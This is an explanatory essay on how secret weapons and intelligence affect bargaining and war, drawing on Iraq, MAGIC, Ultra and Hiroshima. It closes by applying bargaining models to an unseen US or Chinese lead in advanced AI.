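Schram adds that Saddam may have expected the American response to be mild. In December 1998, after Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors, the United States bombed Iraqi weapons facilities for four days. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that Iraq could have absorbed another such strike, and that he had considered it less of a threat than letting Iran see Iraq's weaknesses. As a prisoner, he had reasons to make his decisions look sensible, but recordings made before the war support his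 account. In them, one adviser predicted that the Americans would rely on air strikes because of their experience in Somalia.

If Schram is right, the success of the 1998 bombing made the 2003 invasion more likely by making the threat of invasion less believable. Schram admits that nobody can know how Saddam would have behaved if the United States had been worse at air strikes. His model also fits the case only if refusing inspectors counts as an investment in future strength. Iraq was protecting information about the weapons it still had, which is different from building new ones.

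A more basic objection is that the United States may have had other reasons to invade. Debs and Monteiro's own model allows for an attacker that wants something besides disarmament, such as control of the target's resources. If the Bush administration mainly wanted to remove Saddam, proof that he had no weapons might only have delayed the war. The models also assume the attacker forms its suspicions rationally. If officials interpreted ambiguous reports to fit what they already believed, better intelligence would have helped less than the theory predicts.

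The Iraq War is therefore good evidence that suspicion of a secret programme can help start a war against a state that has no such programme, but weak evidence of how often this happens. The war was also between a superpower and a much weaker state that could not retaliate against American cities.

### Two nuclear-armed great powers

If A's retaliation would leave B with only 0.1 after an attack, instead of the 0.4 in the earlier example, B would rather accept 0.2 than attack, even if it could see the whole programme. A could then arm openly and end up with 0.65. Between great powers that can devastate each other, the models therefore predict fewer preventive wars but more programmes, because the threat of attack that deterred A is no longer credible.

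Powell's condition supports the same conclusion. If two states are evenly matched, B's chance of winning can fall by at most 0.5. A patient B would therefore never start a preventive war that would destroy more than a third of what was at stake, however large the shift. In almost any ordinary dispute, a nuclear war would destroy more than that. It might not if B thought the programme would let A disarm B completely, because B's survival would then be at stake and waiting could look as dangerous as fighting.

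The closest historical case is the American nuclear monopoly after the Second World War, when the United States could have attacked the Soviet nuclear programme without facing nuclear retaliation. President Truman knew that the Soviet Union was working on an atomic bomb. In June 1946 he wrote a note to himself about dropping one on Stalin, but he did nothing to stop the programme, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

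*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) argues that the Americans held back partly because they expected the Soviet Union to take much longer to build a bomb. In this earlier model, a state decides whether to attack based on the shift in power it expects, which depends on how likely the rival is to succeed soon. Suppose that in the first example B's chance of winning falls to 0.1 only if A's programme succeeds, and that B can decide again each year. B then attacks only if it thinks A has more than about a 26% chance of succeeding within the year. The large shift in 1949 could not cause a war if American leaders thought it was many years away.

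Other historians emphasise that the United States was not ready for another war, or that its leaders had moral objections to starting one. Bas and Coe claim only that the expected delay in the Soviet programme was part of the reason the United States did not attack. If they are right, Soviet secrecy about progress helped keep the peace, because it led the Americans to expect a Soviet bomb later than it came. Accurate intelligence in 1948 might have made an attack more tempting. This kind of secrecy is dangerous only when the rival thinks the programme is closer to success than it is.

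The state that is ahead can also start a preventive war. Bas and Coe describe the Musket Wars in early nineteenth-century New Zealand, in which Maori tribes with newly acquired guns tried to destroy or enslave tribes without them. They argue that the armed tribes did so partly because their rivals would soon get guns too. A great power with a secret advantage could reason the same way if it expected its rival to catch up, even if the rival suspected nothing.

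Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that, under the standard models, a rising state should want peace because it will be stronger later, but Germany and Japan were rising and went to war anyway. The argument that states attack because they fear decline may still explain why a rival fears a secret programme, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies it to states close to building superintelligent AI. But the argument can't fully predict who will attack, since it doesn't account for two of the most important great-power aggressors of the last century.

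During the Cold War, the nuclear superpowers interfered with each other's attempts to gain strength without fighting each other directly. For example, the United States armed the rebels when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Schram suggests that growing skill at such operations led to more of these conflicts, because each side could expect the other to respond with limited force. Similarly, a nuclear-armed great power that suspects a rival of having a secret programme is more likely to use sabotage or cyberattacks than to invade.

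## When the secret is knowledge of the rival

Besides secret capabilities, a state can have secret knowledge of its rival, usually because it reads the rival's messages or has a spy in the rival's government. A hidden weapon leaves the rival mistaken about what it can safely demand, whereas a state that breaks the rival's diplomatic cipher can learn what the rival would accept.

In the example where a weak A would settle for 0.4 of the prize and a strong A for 0.7, B gambled because it could not tell which one it faced. If B can learn A's true strength by reading its telegrams, B makes the right offer in either case and there is no war.

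Whether B's gain from reading the telegrams comes at A's expense depends on what B would otherwise have done. If B thinks A is strong with probability 0.3, it would have offered 0.4 and fought A if A was strong. Reading the telegrams prevents that war and raises B's average return from 0.45 to 0.51. A loses nothing, since a strong A gets 0.7 either way. If the probability is 0.7, B would have offered 0.7 whether A was strong or weak, so there was no war to prevent. B's return still rises, from 0.3 to 0.39, but only because it can now give a weak A less.

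### The Washington Naval Conference

In November 1921 the main naval powers met in Washington to limit their fleets. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, wanted Japan to accept six tons of capital ships (the largest warships) for every ten that Britain and the United States each kept, but Japan insisted on seven.

Herbert Yardley ran a codebreaking office in New York that posed as a publisher of commercial codes. According to the NSA history *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, on 2 December his staff decoded a telegram that Tokyo had sent four days earlier. In it, Tokyo told the Japanese delegation to accept six if pressed, because Japan wished to "avoid any clash" with Britain and America. Hughes kept pressing, and Japan agreed about a week later. Yardley compared the negotiation to playing stud poker after seeing the opponent's hole card.

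Without the telegram, Hughes would have had to choose between conceding seven and risking the collapse of the talks, much as B chooses between a safe offer and a gamble. But he had other evidence that Japan would give way. In November its chief delegate, Admiral Kato, had told the press that Japan wanted "slightly greater than 60 percent". Hughes quoted this statement in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, a telegram published by the U.S. State Department. In early December Ambassador Warren reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* that the Japanese foreign minister was willing to yield on the ratio as part of a wider agreement on the Pacific. The NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) describes the conference decrypts as a whole as of "mixed importance", because some arrived after newspapers had carried the same news.

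The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* explains that Kato accepted the lower ratio in return for limits on British and American bases in the western Pacific. In Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), one naval critic thought that Japan's real aim was something other than the ratio and that the quarrel over it was only "a cloud of dust". Yardley's telegram therefore probably made Hughes firmer and the deal quicker. This is good evidence that secret knowledge of a rival helps a state get better terms, but weak evidence that it prevents war, since the immediate danger was an arms race.

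### Reading Japan's messages in 1941

Twenty years later the Americans were again reading Japanese diplomatic messages, under the name MAGIC, and the two countries went to war anyway. Moriyama, in *Japan’s Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941*, points out that Japan was also reading the State Department's most secure telegrams. Both governments drew wrong conclusions from what they read. Japan's army and navy judged, partly from decoded messages, that they could move into southern Indochina without a decisive confrontation as long as they left British and Dutch territory alone. When Japan did so in July, the United States froze its assets and in effect cut off its oil.

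The Americans made a similar mistake about Japan's alliance with Germany. On 1 July Japan's foreign minister, Matsuoka Yosuke, sent a message for the German government, which wanted Japan to attack the Soviet Union. He stressed how much Japan was already doing to help, as an excuse for not joining the war at once. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, took the message as proof that Tokyo and Berlin were jointly deceiving the United States. President Roosevelt agreed that it should mark the end of appeasement in the Pacific. The message was in English, so the mistake was not due to mistranslation.

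Other messages were badly translated. Komatsu, in *The Role of "Magic" Distortions in "Crisis Management"*, argues that American translators made Japan sound more aggressive than it was, and that readers who already distrusted Japan accepted the translations. In one November telegram, Japan meant that it would interpret its obligations to Germany "independently". The translators wrote "automatically", which nearly reversed the meaning. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor treated MAGIC as a remarkable advantage. Komatsu criticises her for relying on the translations without checking the Japanese.

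Even a perfect translation might not have told Washington what Japan would accept. In 1921 Tokyo had settled on a minimum and written it down. In July 1941 its leaders adopted a policy that set out three different directions and put off the main decisions, because the army, the navy and Matsuoka disagreed. Moriyama thinks nobody could have learned from it what Japan intended to do. American codebreakers took about a month to read the version Matsuoka sent to his embassies. They finished in August, just as Japan was proposing a meeting between its prime minister and Roosevelt, and Stimson took the July policy as evidence that the proposal was insincere.

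The two disputes also differed. In 1921 both sides preferred a treaty to an arms race, and Hughes only had to find out the terms. By late 1941 Japan feared its own decline, and neither government trusted the other to keep a bargain. Reading the other side's messages cannot solve a commitment problem, and here it deepened the distrust. Misreading them was probably not enough to cause the war by itself. According to an article in Prologue Magazine, archival research does not support attributing Tokyo's decision to the asset freeze or to the American settlement proposal in November.

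### When intelligence is only partly reliable

Most intelligence is less clear than the telegram of 1921. Suppose B receives a report on whether A is strong, and such reports are right 80% of the time. B combines the report with its earlier suspicion and makes the low offer if it still thinks the chance that A is strong is below 60%.

| Probability that A is strong | Chance of war with no report | With an 80% reliable report | With perfect knowledge |
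|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 6% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 14% | 0% |

When B hardly suspects that A is strong, the report changes nothing, because even after a warning B thinks A is only 17% likely to be strong. At moderate levels of suspicion, the report prevents most wars. But when B would have made the safe offer without the report, the report makes war more likely, because a false report of weakness leads B to gamble. B is still better off on average, so it has reason to keep spying.

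In Arena and Wolford's 2012 model, a state divides its effort between arms and intelligence before bargaining. Spending more on intelligence gives it a more accurate, but still imperfect, report on its opponent's strength. According to Fey's summary in *Learning to Fight* (2015), a rational state may choose a level of spying at which some reports leave war more likely than if it had not spied at all.

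Fey shows that this can happen without any choice between arms and spies. In his model, a state demands a share of the prize without knowing its own chance of winning, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its opponent knows the true figure. If war costs each side 0.1, the state demands 0.9 and the chance of war is 80%. The state then receives one piece of news, which is more likely to be good if its true chance of winning is high. If the news is bad, the state lowers its demand to 0.7, but the chance of war rises to 84%. This is because its opponent is also likely to be stronger than it had assumed, and the smaller demand does not make up for that.

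Bad news has this effect whenever the two sides' war costs add up to less than a quarter of the prize. Fey finds that the same thing can happen even after many pieces of news, and that the danger is certain to disappear only as the uncertainty does. In the same example, though, good news lowers the chance of war to about 67%, so the average over both kinds of news is about 76%, less than the original 80%. States with reconnaissance satellites also had fewer serious disputes, which suggests that better information about a rival usually helps.

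Lindsey (2016), in *Essays on Information and Conflict*, argues that under broad conditions states often do not try to gather information about their opponents, so the ability to spy does not remove uncertainty as a cause of war.

### Learning about oneself

Which side learns a fact can affect the risk of war as much as the fact itself. Gibilisco and colleagues study a state that can test its own forces in secret. To illustrate with their formulas, suppose war costs each side 0.1, and A's return from war, after that cost, could be anything between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on how well its army would fight. If neither side knows more than that, A expects 0.4, B offers 0.4 and A accepts. If A has tested its army and B knows this but not the result, B's best offer is 0.3, and A refuses it two times in three. If B also learned the result, it could match its offer to A's strength and avoid war.

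B's offer of 0.4 also tempts A to run the test, because it leaves A on the borderline between accepting and fighting, where news about its own army is most likely to change its decision. In this example, A would give up as much as 0.075 of the prize to learn the result.

Self-knowledge has the opposite effect in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026), which models a crisis where neither side makes offers. Two states, each unsure how much it would gain by winning, escalate until one gives way or a disastrous accident leaves both with nothing. Better information about its own gain makes a state give way sooner if it stands to gain little and hold out longer if it stands to gain a lot. The first effect is stronger because the crisis ends as soon as either side concedes.

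Suppose giving way safely is worth 1, and each state's estimate of its extra gain from winning is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. By Sorokin and Winter's formula, the crisis then has about a 73% chance of ending peacefully. If better information spreads the estimates between 0 and 2, with the same average, the chance rises to 79%. If the stakes are higher instead, so that the estimates range from 1.5 to 2.5, it drops to 54%.

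Secret knowledge usually belongs to only one side. If the two states start out alike, a small improvement in one state's information helps half as much as improving both. If they start out different, the same one-sided improvement can make disaster more likely. The model covers only what a state knows about its own stakes, so it does not show what happens when one side reads the other's messages.

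### Knowledge that also wins battles

A state that breaks a rival's cipher may learn how the rival would fight as well as what it would accept. Suppose A believes it has an even chance of winning, but B has read A's war plans and would actually win 80% of the time. If war costs each side 0.1 of the value in dispute, A insists on a share of at least 0.4 and B will concede at most 0.3. They fight even though B knows exactly what A would accept, because B's knowledge of the plans gives it an advantage that A doesn't know about. If B explained its confidence, A would change its plans and ciphers.

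The effect of reading a rival's messages depends largely on which messages they are. Diplomatic telegrams mostly show the rival's terms, as in 1921. Reading military orders, as Britain did through Ultra, mostly makes a state stronger. MAGIC gave the Americans little knowledge of military orders because it covered diplomatic traffic, and Japan did not tell even its German allies about the plan to attack Pearl Harbor.

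Intercepted messages are also useful only while the rival writes honestly. If A suspected that B was reading its telegrams, a weak A could send its ambassador false instructions to accept nothing below 0.7, and the intercepts would be no more credible than a public boast. Matsuoka may have considered something like this. Germany had warned Japan that its codes were insecure, and Moriyama raises the possibility that Matsuoka circulated the July policy hoping the British and Americans would read it.

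A state that learns its rival is weak may also start a dispute it would otherwise have avoided. Suppose each side holds half the prize, and A's chance of winning a war is 0.6 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. If B thinks A is 75% likely to be strong, it expects 0.4 from war after losses from fighting, which is less than the 0.5 it already holds, so it leaves A alone. If B discovers that A is weak, it expects 0.7 and can demand at least that much.

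Around the time of the naval conference, the United States also used decrypts in a dispute over Yap, a Pacific island where several telegraph cables met. The NSA's *Yardley and Yap* reports that they showed Japan was eager to settle and Britain and France were beginning to abandon Japan. Hughes pressed harder and won the cable rights he wanted, in return for recognising Japan's control of the island.

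Japan gave way peacefully, as a weak A should, because a weak A would get only 0.1 from fighting. The danger is that a weak A doesn't know B has discovered its weakness. It may mistake B's new demand for a bluff and refuse, expecting B to become cautious again.

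## How hidden advantages lengthen or shorten a war

Losing battles can show a government that it underestimated an enemy with a secret advantage, and it may then offer terms that it refused before the war. How long this takes depends on how clearly the advantage shows in battle, and the side that has it may have good reasons to keep it hidden.

### How fighting reveals strength

In *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, Slantchev (2003) models a war as a series of battles over a fixed number of military objectives. The winner of each battle gains one objective, and a side that loses them all must accept whatever terms the victor imposes. Between battles, the two sides take turns proposing a settlement. As in the simpler bargaining models, they fight only when one side doesn't know the odds of winning.

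The uninformed side learns from battles and negotiations. A weak army can't fake a string of victories, but a single battle is poor evidence because weak armies sometimes win. A weak side can bluff in its offers, but refusing a reasonable one means fighting another battle, which it is more likely to lose. Slantchev finds that negotiations reveal more than battles do. The two sides can settle long before either is sure to lose, because they only need to agree roughly on how likely each outcome is.

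In a correction with the same title, Slantchev (2006) fixed a mistake in the proof. In the original, a moderately strong opponent makes an acceptable offer after one battle and only the strongest holds out. In the corrected version, the moderately strong and the strongest opponent, if patient, both make demands they know will be refused. Their demands then reveal nothing about their strength, so the other side has to learn from the fighting and from which of its offers they reject. The main conclusions still hold, including that patient states fight longer because they are willing to wait for a better deal.

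Two related models use simpler bargaining rules. In Powell's, only the uninformed side makes offers, and it raises them each time its opponent refuses. It can become more pessimistic during the war but never more hopeful. In *The Dynamics of Bargaining and War* (2007), Filson and Werner build on their earlier model, in which each battle uses up some of both sides' limited resources. In that model, a war can begin because the attacker underestimates the defender, who then fights to show that it need not concede so much. Slantchev's model is the most useful for studying secrets because a victory can make the uninformed side hopeful again, even when its opponent is strong.

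### How many battles it takes

Suppose B enters a war believing there is a 10% chance that A is strong. B will meet a strong A's terms once that probability passes 60%, the threshold in the earlier bargaining example. B expects a strong A to win 80% of battles and a weak A to win 50%. In this simplified example, B learns only from battles.

B's odds that A is strong start at 1 to 9. Each victory for A multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each defeat multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A probability of 0.6 means odds of 1.5, so the odds have to grow by a factor of 13.5. Five straight victories multiply them by about 10.5 and six by about 16.8, so A needs six straight victories to raise B's probability above 0.6.

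Even if A is strong, it will usually lose some battles, and each defeat cancels about two victories. At an 80% win rate, A's lead grows by an average of 0.4 victories per battle (0.8 − 2 × 0.2), so building a lead of six takes about 15 battles on average. The table shows what B would believe after ten battles.

| A's victories in ten battles | B's probability that A is strong |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1% |
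| 6 | 5% |
| 7 | 16% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 9 | 75% |
| 10 | 92% |

If A is weak, it has about a 6% chance of a lucky run that convinces B it is strong, which is one reason a weak state might fight a war it expects to lose. Slantchev finds that uncertainty helps weak states, which can fight briefly and then settle for more than they would get if their opponent knew they were weak. Strong states do worse because they have to fight to prove their strength.

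B learns faster when the hidden advantage is larger. In a numerical example in Slantchev's correction, the uninformed side also starts with a 10% suspicion that its opponent is strong. It expects to win 75% of battles against a moderate opponent but only 15% against a strong one. One defeat raises its suspicion to 27%, and three in a row would raise it to 81%. A very large advantage that its owner uses in every battle should therefore lead to a short war.

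Most wars between states last less than six months. Longer wars are harder to explain as the two sides learning each other's strength, but in the draft paper *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, Fearon and Jin (2021) find that private information about military capability can keep a war going for a long time under reasonable assumptions. In their model, the chance of a settlement is high at the start of a war, falls, and then rises again if the war continues. Hidden strength may therefore still explain a long war, even if the two sides bargain throughout.

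### Holding a secret back

Suppose a strong A holds back in some battles to protect its secret, and so wins only 60% of all its battles. Because each defeat cancels two victories, A's lead falls by an average of 0.2 victories per battle (0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.2). After A wins six of ten battles, B's suspicion that A is strong has fallen from 10% to 5%.

A wins six battles in ten, which is more than a weak army would be expected to win, yet B becomes more confident that A is weak. B expects a strong A to win 80% of the time, so six wins in ten looks more like a weak army having some luck. In this example, A has to win about two battles in three to keep B from growing more confident that it is weak. A lucky run early in the war could still convince B that A is strong, but the chance of that is only about 31%.

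B would avoid this mistake if it knew that a strong opponent might hold back. But B would then have to distinguish a 60% win rate from a 50% one, which would take about 130 battles on average. Holding back the secret capability lengthens the war whether or not B knows that a strong opponent might do so, unless holding back lets A win outright later.

A secret that works only once can lead the losing side to overestimate its enemy. If A wins a battle by exploiting a flaw that B then repairs, the victory is a poor guide to the next battle. B will concede too much if it expects A to keep winning the same way, but it has little reason to concede anything if it is confident that it has repaired the flaw.

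Slantchev notes that new weapons or methods developed during a war can also lengthen or shorten it. A state that has become stronger may reject terms it would have accepted earlier, which prolongs the fighting. But if the stronger side makes the advance, its weaker opponent may see that it has nothing more to gain by fighting on. If the advance is secret, it is likely at first only to prolong the war, because the opponent doesn't yet know its position has worsened.

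### Ultra and the war against Germany

In work known as Ultra, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read many German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine. In *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992), the historian Hinsley, who had worked at Bletchley Park during the war, traced how Ultra affected each campaign.

Secrecy limited how the Allies could use what they read. In 1940 the codebreakers decrypted many German messages about the campaign in Norway, but British forces could not use them because Britain lacked the procedures and expertise to pass the decrypts on securely. Later, commanders often needed a cover story before they could act. If decrypts revealed the position of a supply convoy, for example, the British might fly a reconnaissance aircraft within sight of its crew before attacking, so that the Germans would think the aircraft had found it.

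The German navy investigated several times whether the Allies were reading its messages, and concluded that Enigma was secure. It looked for other explanations for its losses, such as spies, radar and radio direction-finding. Radar and direction-finding were plausible explanations because the Allies were improving both. Events in late 1942 show how much a German discovery might have harmed the Allies. U-boats (German submarines) returned to the North Atlantic that autumn with a new Enigma key that Bletchley could not break, and Allied shipping losses rose sharply until the codebreakers solved it in December.

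Ultra had its clearest effect at sea. In the four months to the end of June 1941, U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month. Bletchley then began to read naval Enigma almost as quickly as the Germans sent it, and the Allies steered convoys around the waiting submarines. Losses fell to 120,000 tons a month in the second half of the year. Hinsley cites a calculation that this saved about 350 ships.

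In North Africa, Ultra helped the British find and sink the ships that supplied the German commander, Erwin Rommel. The British commander, Claude Auchinleck, thought that without it Rommel "would certainly have got through to Cairo" in the summer of 1942. But from January to June of that year, Germany was reading the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo, and in that period Rommel won a major victory at Gazala. By July the Germans had lost this source, the British were reading German army messages within about a day, and Rommel failed to break through at El Alamein. Gazala was therefore a poor guide to the two armies' chances a few weeks later.

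Before the Normandy landings in June 1944, the Allies had located 58 German divisions in the west, largely through Ultra. Hinsley found only two errors in these locations that mattered in the fighting. He argues that the margins were so narrow that the landings would have been impracticable or would have failed without this information. He thinks the Allies might have had to wait until 1946 to invade if U-boats and the loss of Egypt had also delayed them. The British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998* reports his overall estimate that the war would have lasted at least one year longer without Ultra, and perhaps two.

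There are several reasons to doubt this estimate. Hinsley bases it on how long the landing in France would have been delayed without Ultra, but the war could have ended in some other way first. The Soviet Union was fighting most of the German army and might have defeated it anyway, and the United States had atomic bombs by the summer of 1945. Hinsley accepts that nobody can say how either would have affected the outcome. He also says that Ultra was only one cause of some of the victories it helped win. At El Alamein in October 1942, Britain's advantage of about five to one in tanks and in the air mattered more, and in the Atlantic in 1943 the Allies also had better radar, more aircraft and stronger escorts. Ultra probably shortened the war, but the figure of one or two years is the judgement of someone who helped produce the intelligence.

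Whether Ultra made Germany more willing to settle is a separate question. Unlike the A that holds back in the example, the Allies used their secret heavily and disguised where their information came from. German leaders could therefore learn that the Allies were strong from their own losses of ships and battles, without knowing about the codebreaking.

The disguise may still have encouraged false hopes, because a navy that blamed radar for its losses could expect better submarines to solve the problem. Germany was preparing to bring revolutionary U-boats into service from early 1945. But even if Germany had judged its prospects accurately, the two sides would probably not have made a deal. In January 1943 the Allies announced they would accept only unconditional surrender. Slantchev adds that the Western Allies feared that accepting less might split their alliance with the Soviet Union. Hitler,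 for his part, refused to surrender even when Soviet troops were in Berlin. Ultra therefore shortened the war mainly by helping the Allies defeat Germany sooner.

### The atomic bomb and Japan's surrender

The United States kept its atomic bomb secret until it used it. On 26 July 1945 the Allies threatened Japan with "prompt and utter destruction" if it did not surrender, but did not mention the bomb. Japan did not accept, and an American atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August and invaded Manchuria the next day, a few hours before a second atomic bomb hit Nagasaki. On 10 August Japan offered to surrender if the emperor could keep his authority, and on 14 August it accepted the Allied terms.

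Ultra worked for years because Germany did not know about it, whereas the atomic bomb could put pressure on Japan's leaders only once they knew it existed. Some Japanese officers doubted at first that the weapon was atomic, or that the United States had many more. Using the bomb also revealed little that Japan could act on, because Japan could not build a defence against it in the time it had left.

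Historians disagree about how much the atomic bomb contributed to Japan's surrender. Sadao Asada argues that the bomb was the decisive shock and let Japan's leaders accept defeat without blaming the army. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa puts more weight on the Soviet attack, because Japan had hoped Moscow would help it negotiate better terms. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 without the bomb or the Soviet attack, though later historians have questioned whether its evidence supported this.

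The timing makes these causes very hard to separate. When Japan's six most senior leaders met on 9 August, they already knew about Hiroshima and the Soviet invasion, and news of Nagasaki arrived while they talked. They still split three to three over what terms to demand, and the emperor had to break the deadlock. Japan's army had planned to make an American invasion so bloody that the Allies would offer better terms, but with atomic bombs the Americans might not need to invade. The Soviet attack ended Japan's hope that the Soviets would mediate. Both shocks probably mattered, and it isn't clear that either would have been enough alone.

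Japan's leaders also knew before August 1945 that they were losing. The bomb mainly changed their view of how much more they would suffer by holding out, rather than their view of who would win. Japan's surrender is therefore weak evidence that revealing a secret weapon would end a war while the enemy still had reason to hope for victory.

Statistical evidence also suggests that a sudden shock is seldom enough to bring a settlement. *Learning from the Battlefield* (Weisiger 2016) uses data on when soldiers died in each war between states. Settlement was more likely after more extensive fighting, and countries were more likely to concede when their battlefield results had worsened. Short bursts of intense fighting did not make settlement more likely. These findings support the idea that governments learn by fighting, but suggest that they judge by a long record.

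Weisiger also finds that a government's response to bad news depends on who is in power. New leaders with no political ties to those who began the war are more likely to take office when it is going badly, and more likely to end it. This pattern is strongest in autocracies. A leader whose career depends on the war may keep fighting even after learning that it is going badly.

### Wars that continue after the facts are plain

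Learning who is stronger does not help end a war if the two sides face a commitment problem, in which neither trusts the other to keep a peace. Reiter argues in *How Wars End* that a state may then refuse any compromise and try to win completely, even after serious defeats. One of his cases is Britain, which had plenty of evidence of German strength after France fell in 1940 but did not ask for terms. That evidence gave Britain reason to be pessimistic about the war, but it also made a deal look less safe, because a stronger Germany could more easily break one.

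In a review of the book, Slantchev reports Reiter's count that about a quarter of wars between 1815 and 1992 ended in conquest or with the winner imposing a new government. Reiter gives four reasons why the other wars stopped earlier. A state may lose hope of winning, or expect the costs of continuing to rise steeply. It may capture territory that makes a future attack harder, or a third party may guarantee the peace. Slantchev objects that these reasons don't fully explain why states have to fight first, since they could foresee rising costs, divide the territory or find a guarantor before the war.

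The last fifteen months of the Korean War show how hard it can be to tell which obstacle to peace is prolonging a war. The front had hardly moved, both sides were suffering heavy losses, and the only issue left was whether to return prisoners who did not want to go home. Reiter argues that the United States feared that returning them all would strengthen the Communist side enough to tempt it to break the peace. Slantchev knows of no evidence for this and suggests that domestic politics is a better explanation. Either way, more information about the military balance would probably not have ended the war.

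Uncertainty about a rival's aims can also outlast uncertainty about its strength. *Slow to Learn*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, models a state that does not know how far its opponent wants to conquer it. In a single take-it-or-leave-it negotiation, this has the same effect as not knowing the opponent's chance of winning. But when the two sides bargain during a war, the fighting does not fully reveal the opponent's aims. Battles show much less about what a government would do after winning than about how well its army fights.

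Weisiger's *Logics of War* compares explanations for why a few wars become so long and destructive. Leaders who expected an easy victory usually discover their mistake quickly, after fairly few casualties, and can then negotiate. The worst wars tend to begin when a state attacks because it fears decline. Its victim may conclude that the attacker will always be dangerous and demand unconditional surrender, as the Allies did in the Second World War.

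Secret weapons can cause either kind of war. If B attacks because it doesn't know about A's weapon, losing battles to that weapon gives B a reason to settle. If B attacks because it suspects that A is building one, early defeats may only confirm its fears, and A has learned that B is willing to start a war over a suspicion.

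## What an unseen lead in advanced AI would do to the risk of war

The United States and China each know that the other is training powerful AI models, but neither can easily tell how good the other's best models are or how much they would help in a war. An unseen AI lead is therefore more like a new warship that rivals can see but whose performance in battle they cannot judge than like a broken cipher, which the victim may never suspect.

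In the most extreme case, only one state has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers on the subject disagree about whether this would give that state a decisive strategic advantage, a position so strong that no rival could stop it from getting what it wanted.

### What a rival cannot see

AI companies have stronger models than the ones they release. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had paused model launches and planned to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. It had also delayed the start of training for its next model by at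 least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend).

A foreign government can test a released model by using it, but it has to spy or guess to learn what an unreleased one can do. A pause in releases can therefore make a lead harder to see, even if the company's motive is safety. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Public statements about a pause are also hard to check. One reader asked in reply whether Anthropic might just have finished one stage of training and be moving on to the next, as it would have done anyway.

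A whole programme would be much harder to hide. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think China would probably notice if the United States were close to superintelligence, because it could monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and the activity of researchers. This is a good reason to doubt that a state could hide the programme, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could hide how capable the resulting model was. Satellite images can show the size of a data centre but not the training methods used there, and a better method can produce a stronger model from the same chips.

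The leading state may not know how much its lead is worth either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often misleading. A model that designs a better torpedo does not help a navy until someone has built the torpedo and crews have learned to use it. In the United States, companies own the strongest models, so officials may know less about them than the companies' engineers do.

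A rival may not distinguish between a company's capabilities and a government's. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes a study of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. China could therefore overestimate what the American government can do with a model that the government does not control.

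Official boasts are weak evidence of how large a lead is. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States is ahead of China and will stay ahead, but he would have reason to say this whether the lead was one month or three years. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but a state hiding a fast programme would want to give the same impression.

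### The bargaining model with a very large lead

Suppose that, in the earlier bargaining model, an unseen AI lead raises A's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.95. The 0.95 is an invented figure that represents a near-decisive advantage.

If war costs each side 0.1 of the prize, B gambles on a low offer when the probability that A has the lead is below

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.2) = 0.69.

B therefore has to be about 69% sure that A has the lead before it makes an offer that a strong A would accept. If war does 0.5 of damage to each side, as a nuclear war might, the threshold falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 1.0), or about 31%.

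The two sides' beliefs can also rule out every deal, but only if their estimates of A's chance of winning differ by more than the total costs of war, and they can differ by at most 0.45. If total costs are 0.2, no deal is possible when A is certain of its lead and B thinks that lead is less than about 56% likely. If total costs are 1.0, the estimates can never differ by enough to rule out every deal.

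The last row of the table adds a case in which the lead also protects A from most of B's retaliation.

| Costs of war | Least a strong A will accept | B gambles if it thinks the lead is less likely than | Can optimism rule out every deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for each side | 0.85 | 69% | Yes |
| 0.5 for each side | 0.45 | 31% | No |
| 0.05 for a strong A, 0.5 for a weak A and for B | 0.90 | 62% | No |

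The 31% figure probably exaggerates the danger of nuclear war. At those costs a weak A expects 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 from fighting, so B's "low offer" is nothing. A real government would hardly expect a nuclear-armed rival to give up everything in dispute. If each side already held half the prize and neither had to make an offer, even a strong A would expect only 0.45 from war, less than the half it already held, so it would stay at peace.

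But this reassuring result assumes that the AI lead changes who would win without changing how much the winner would suffer. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes a decisive advantage, which leaves almost no chance of failure, from an "overwhelming" one, which also brings success with almost no harm to the winner. If AI let A destroy most of B's nuclear forces before B could use them, a strong A could expect 0.9 from war and would no longer be satisfied with half. B would also gamble at twice the level of suspicion.

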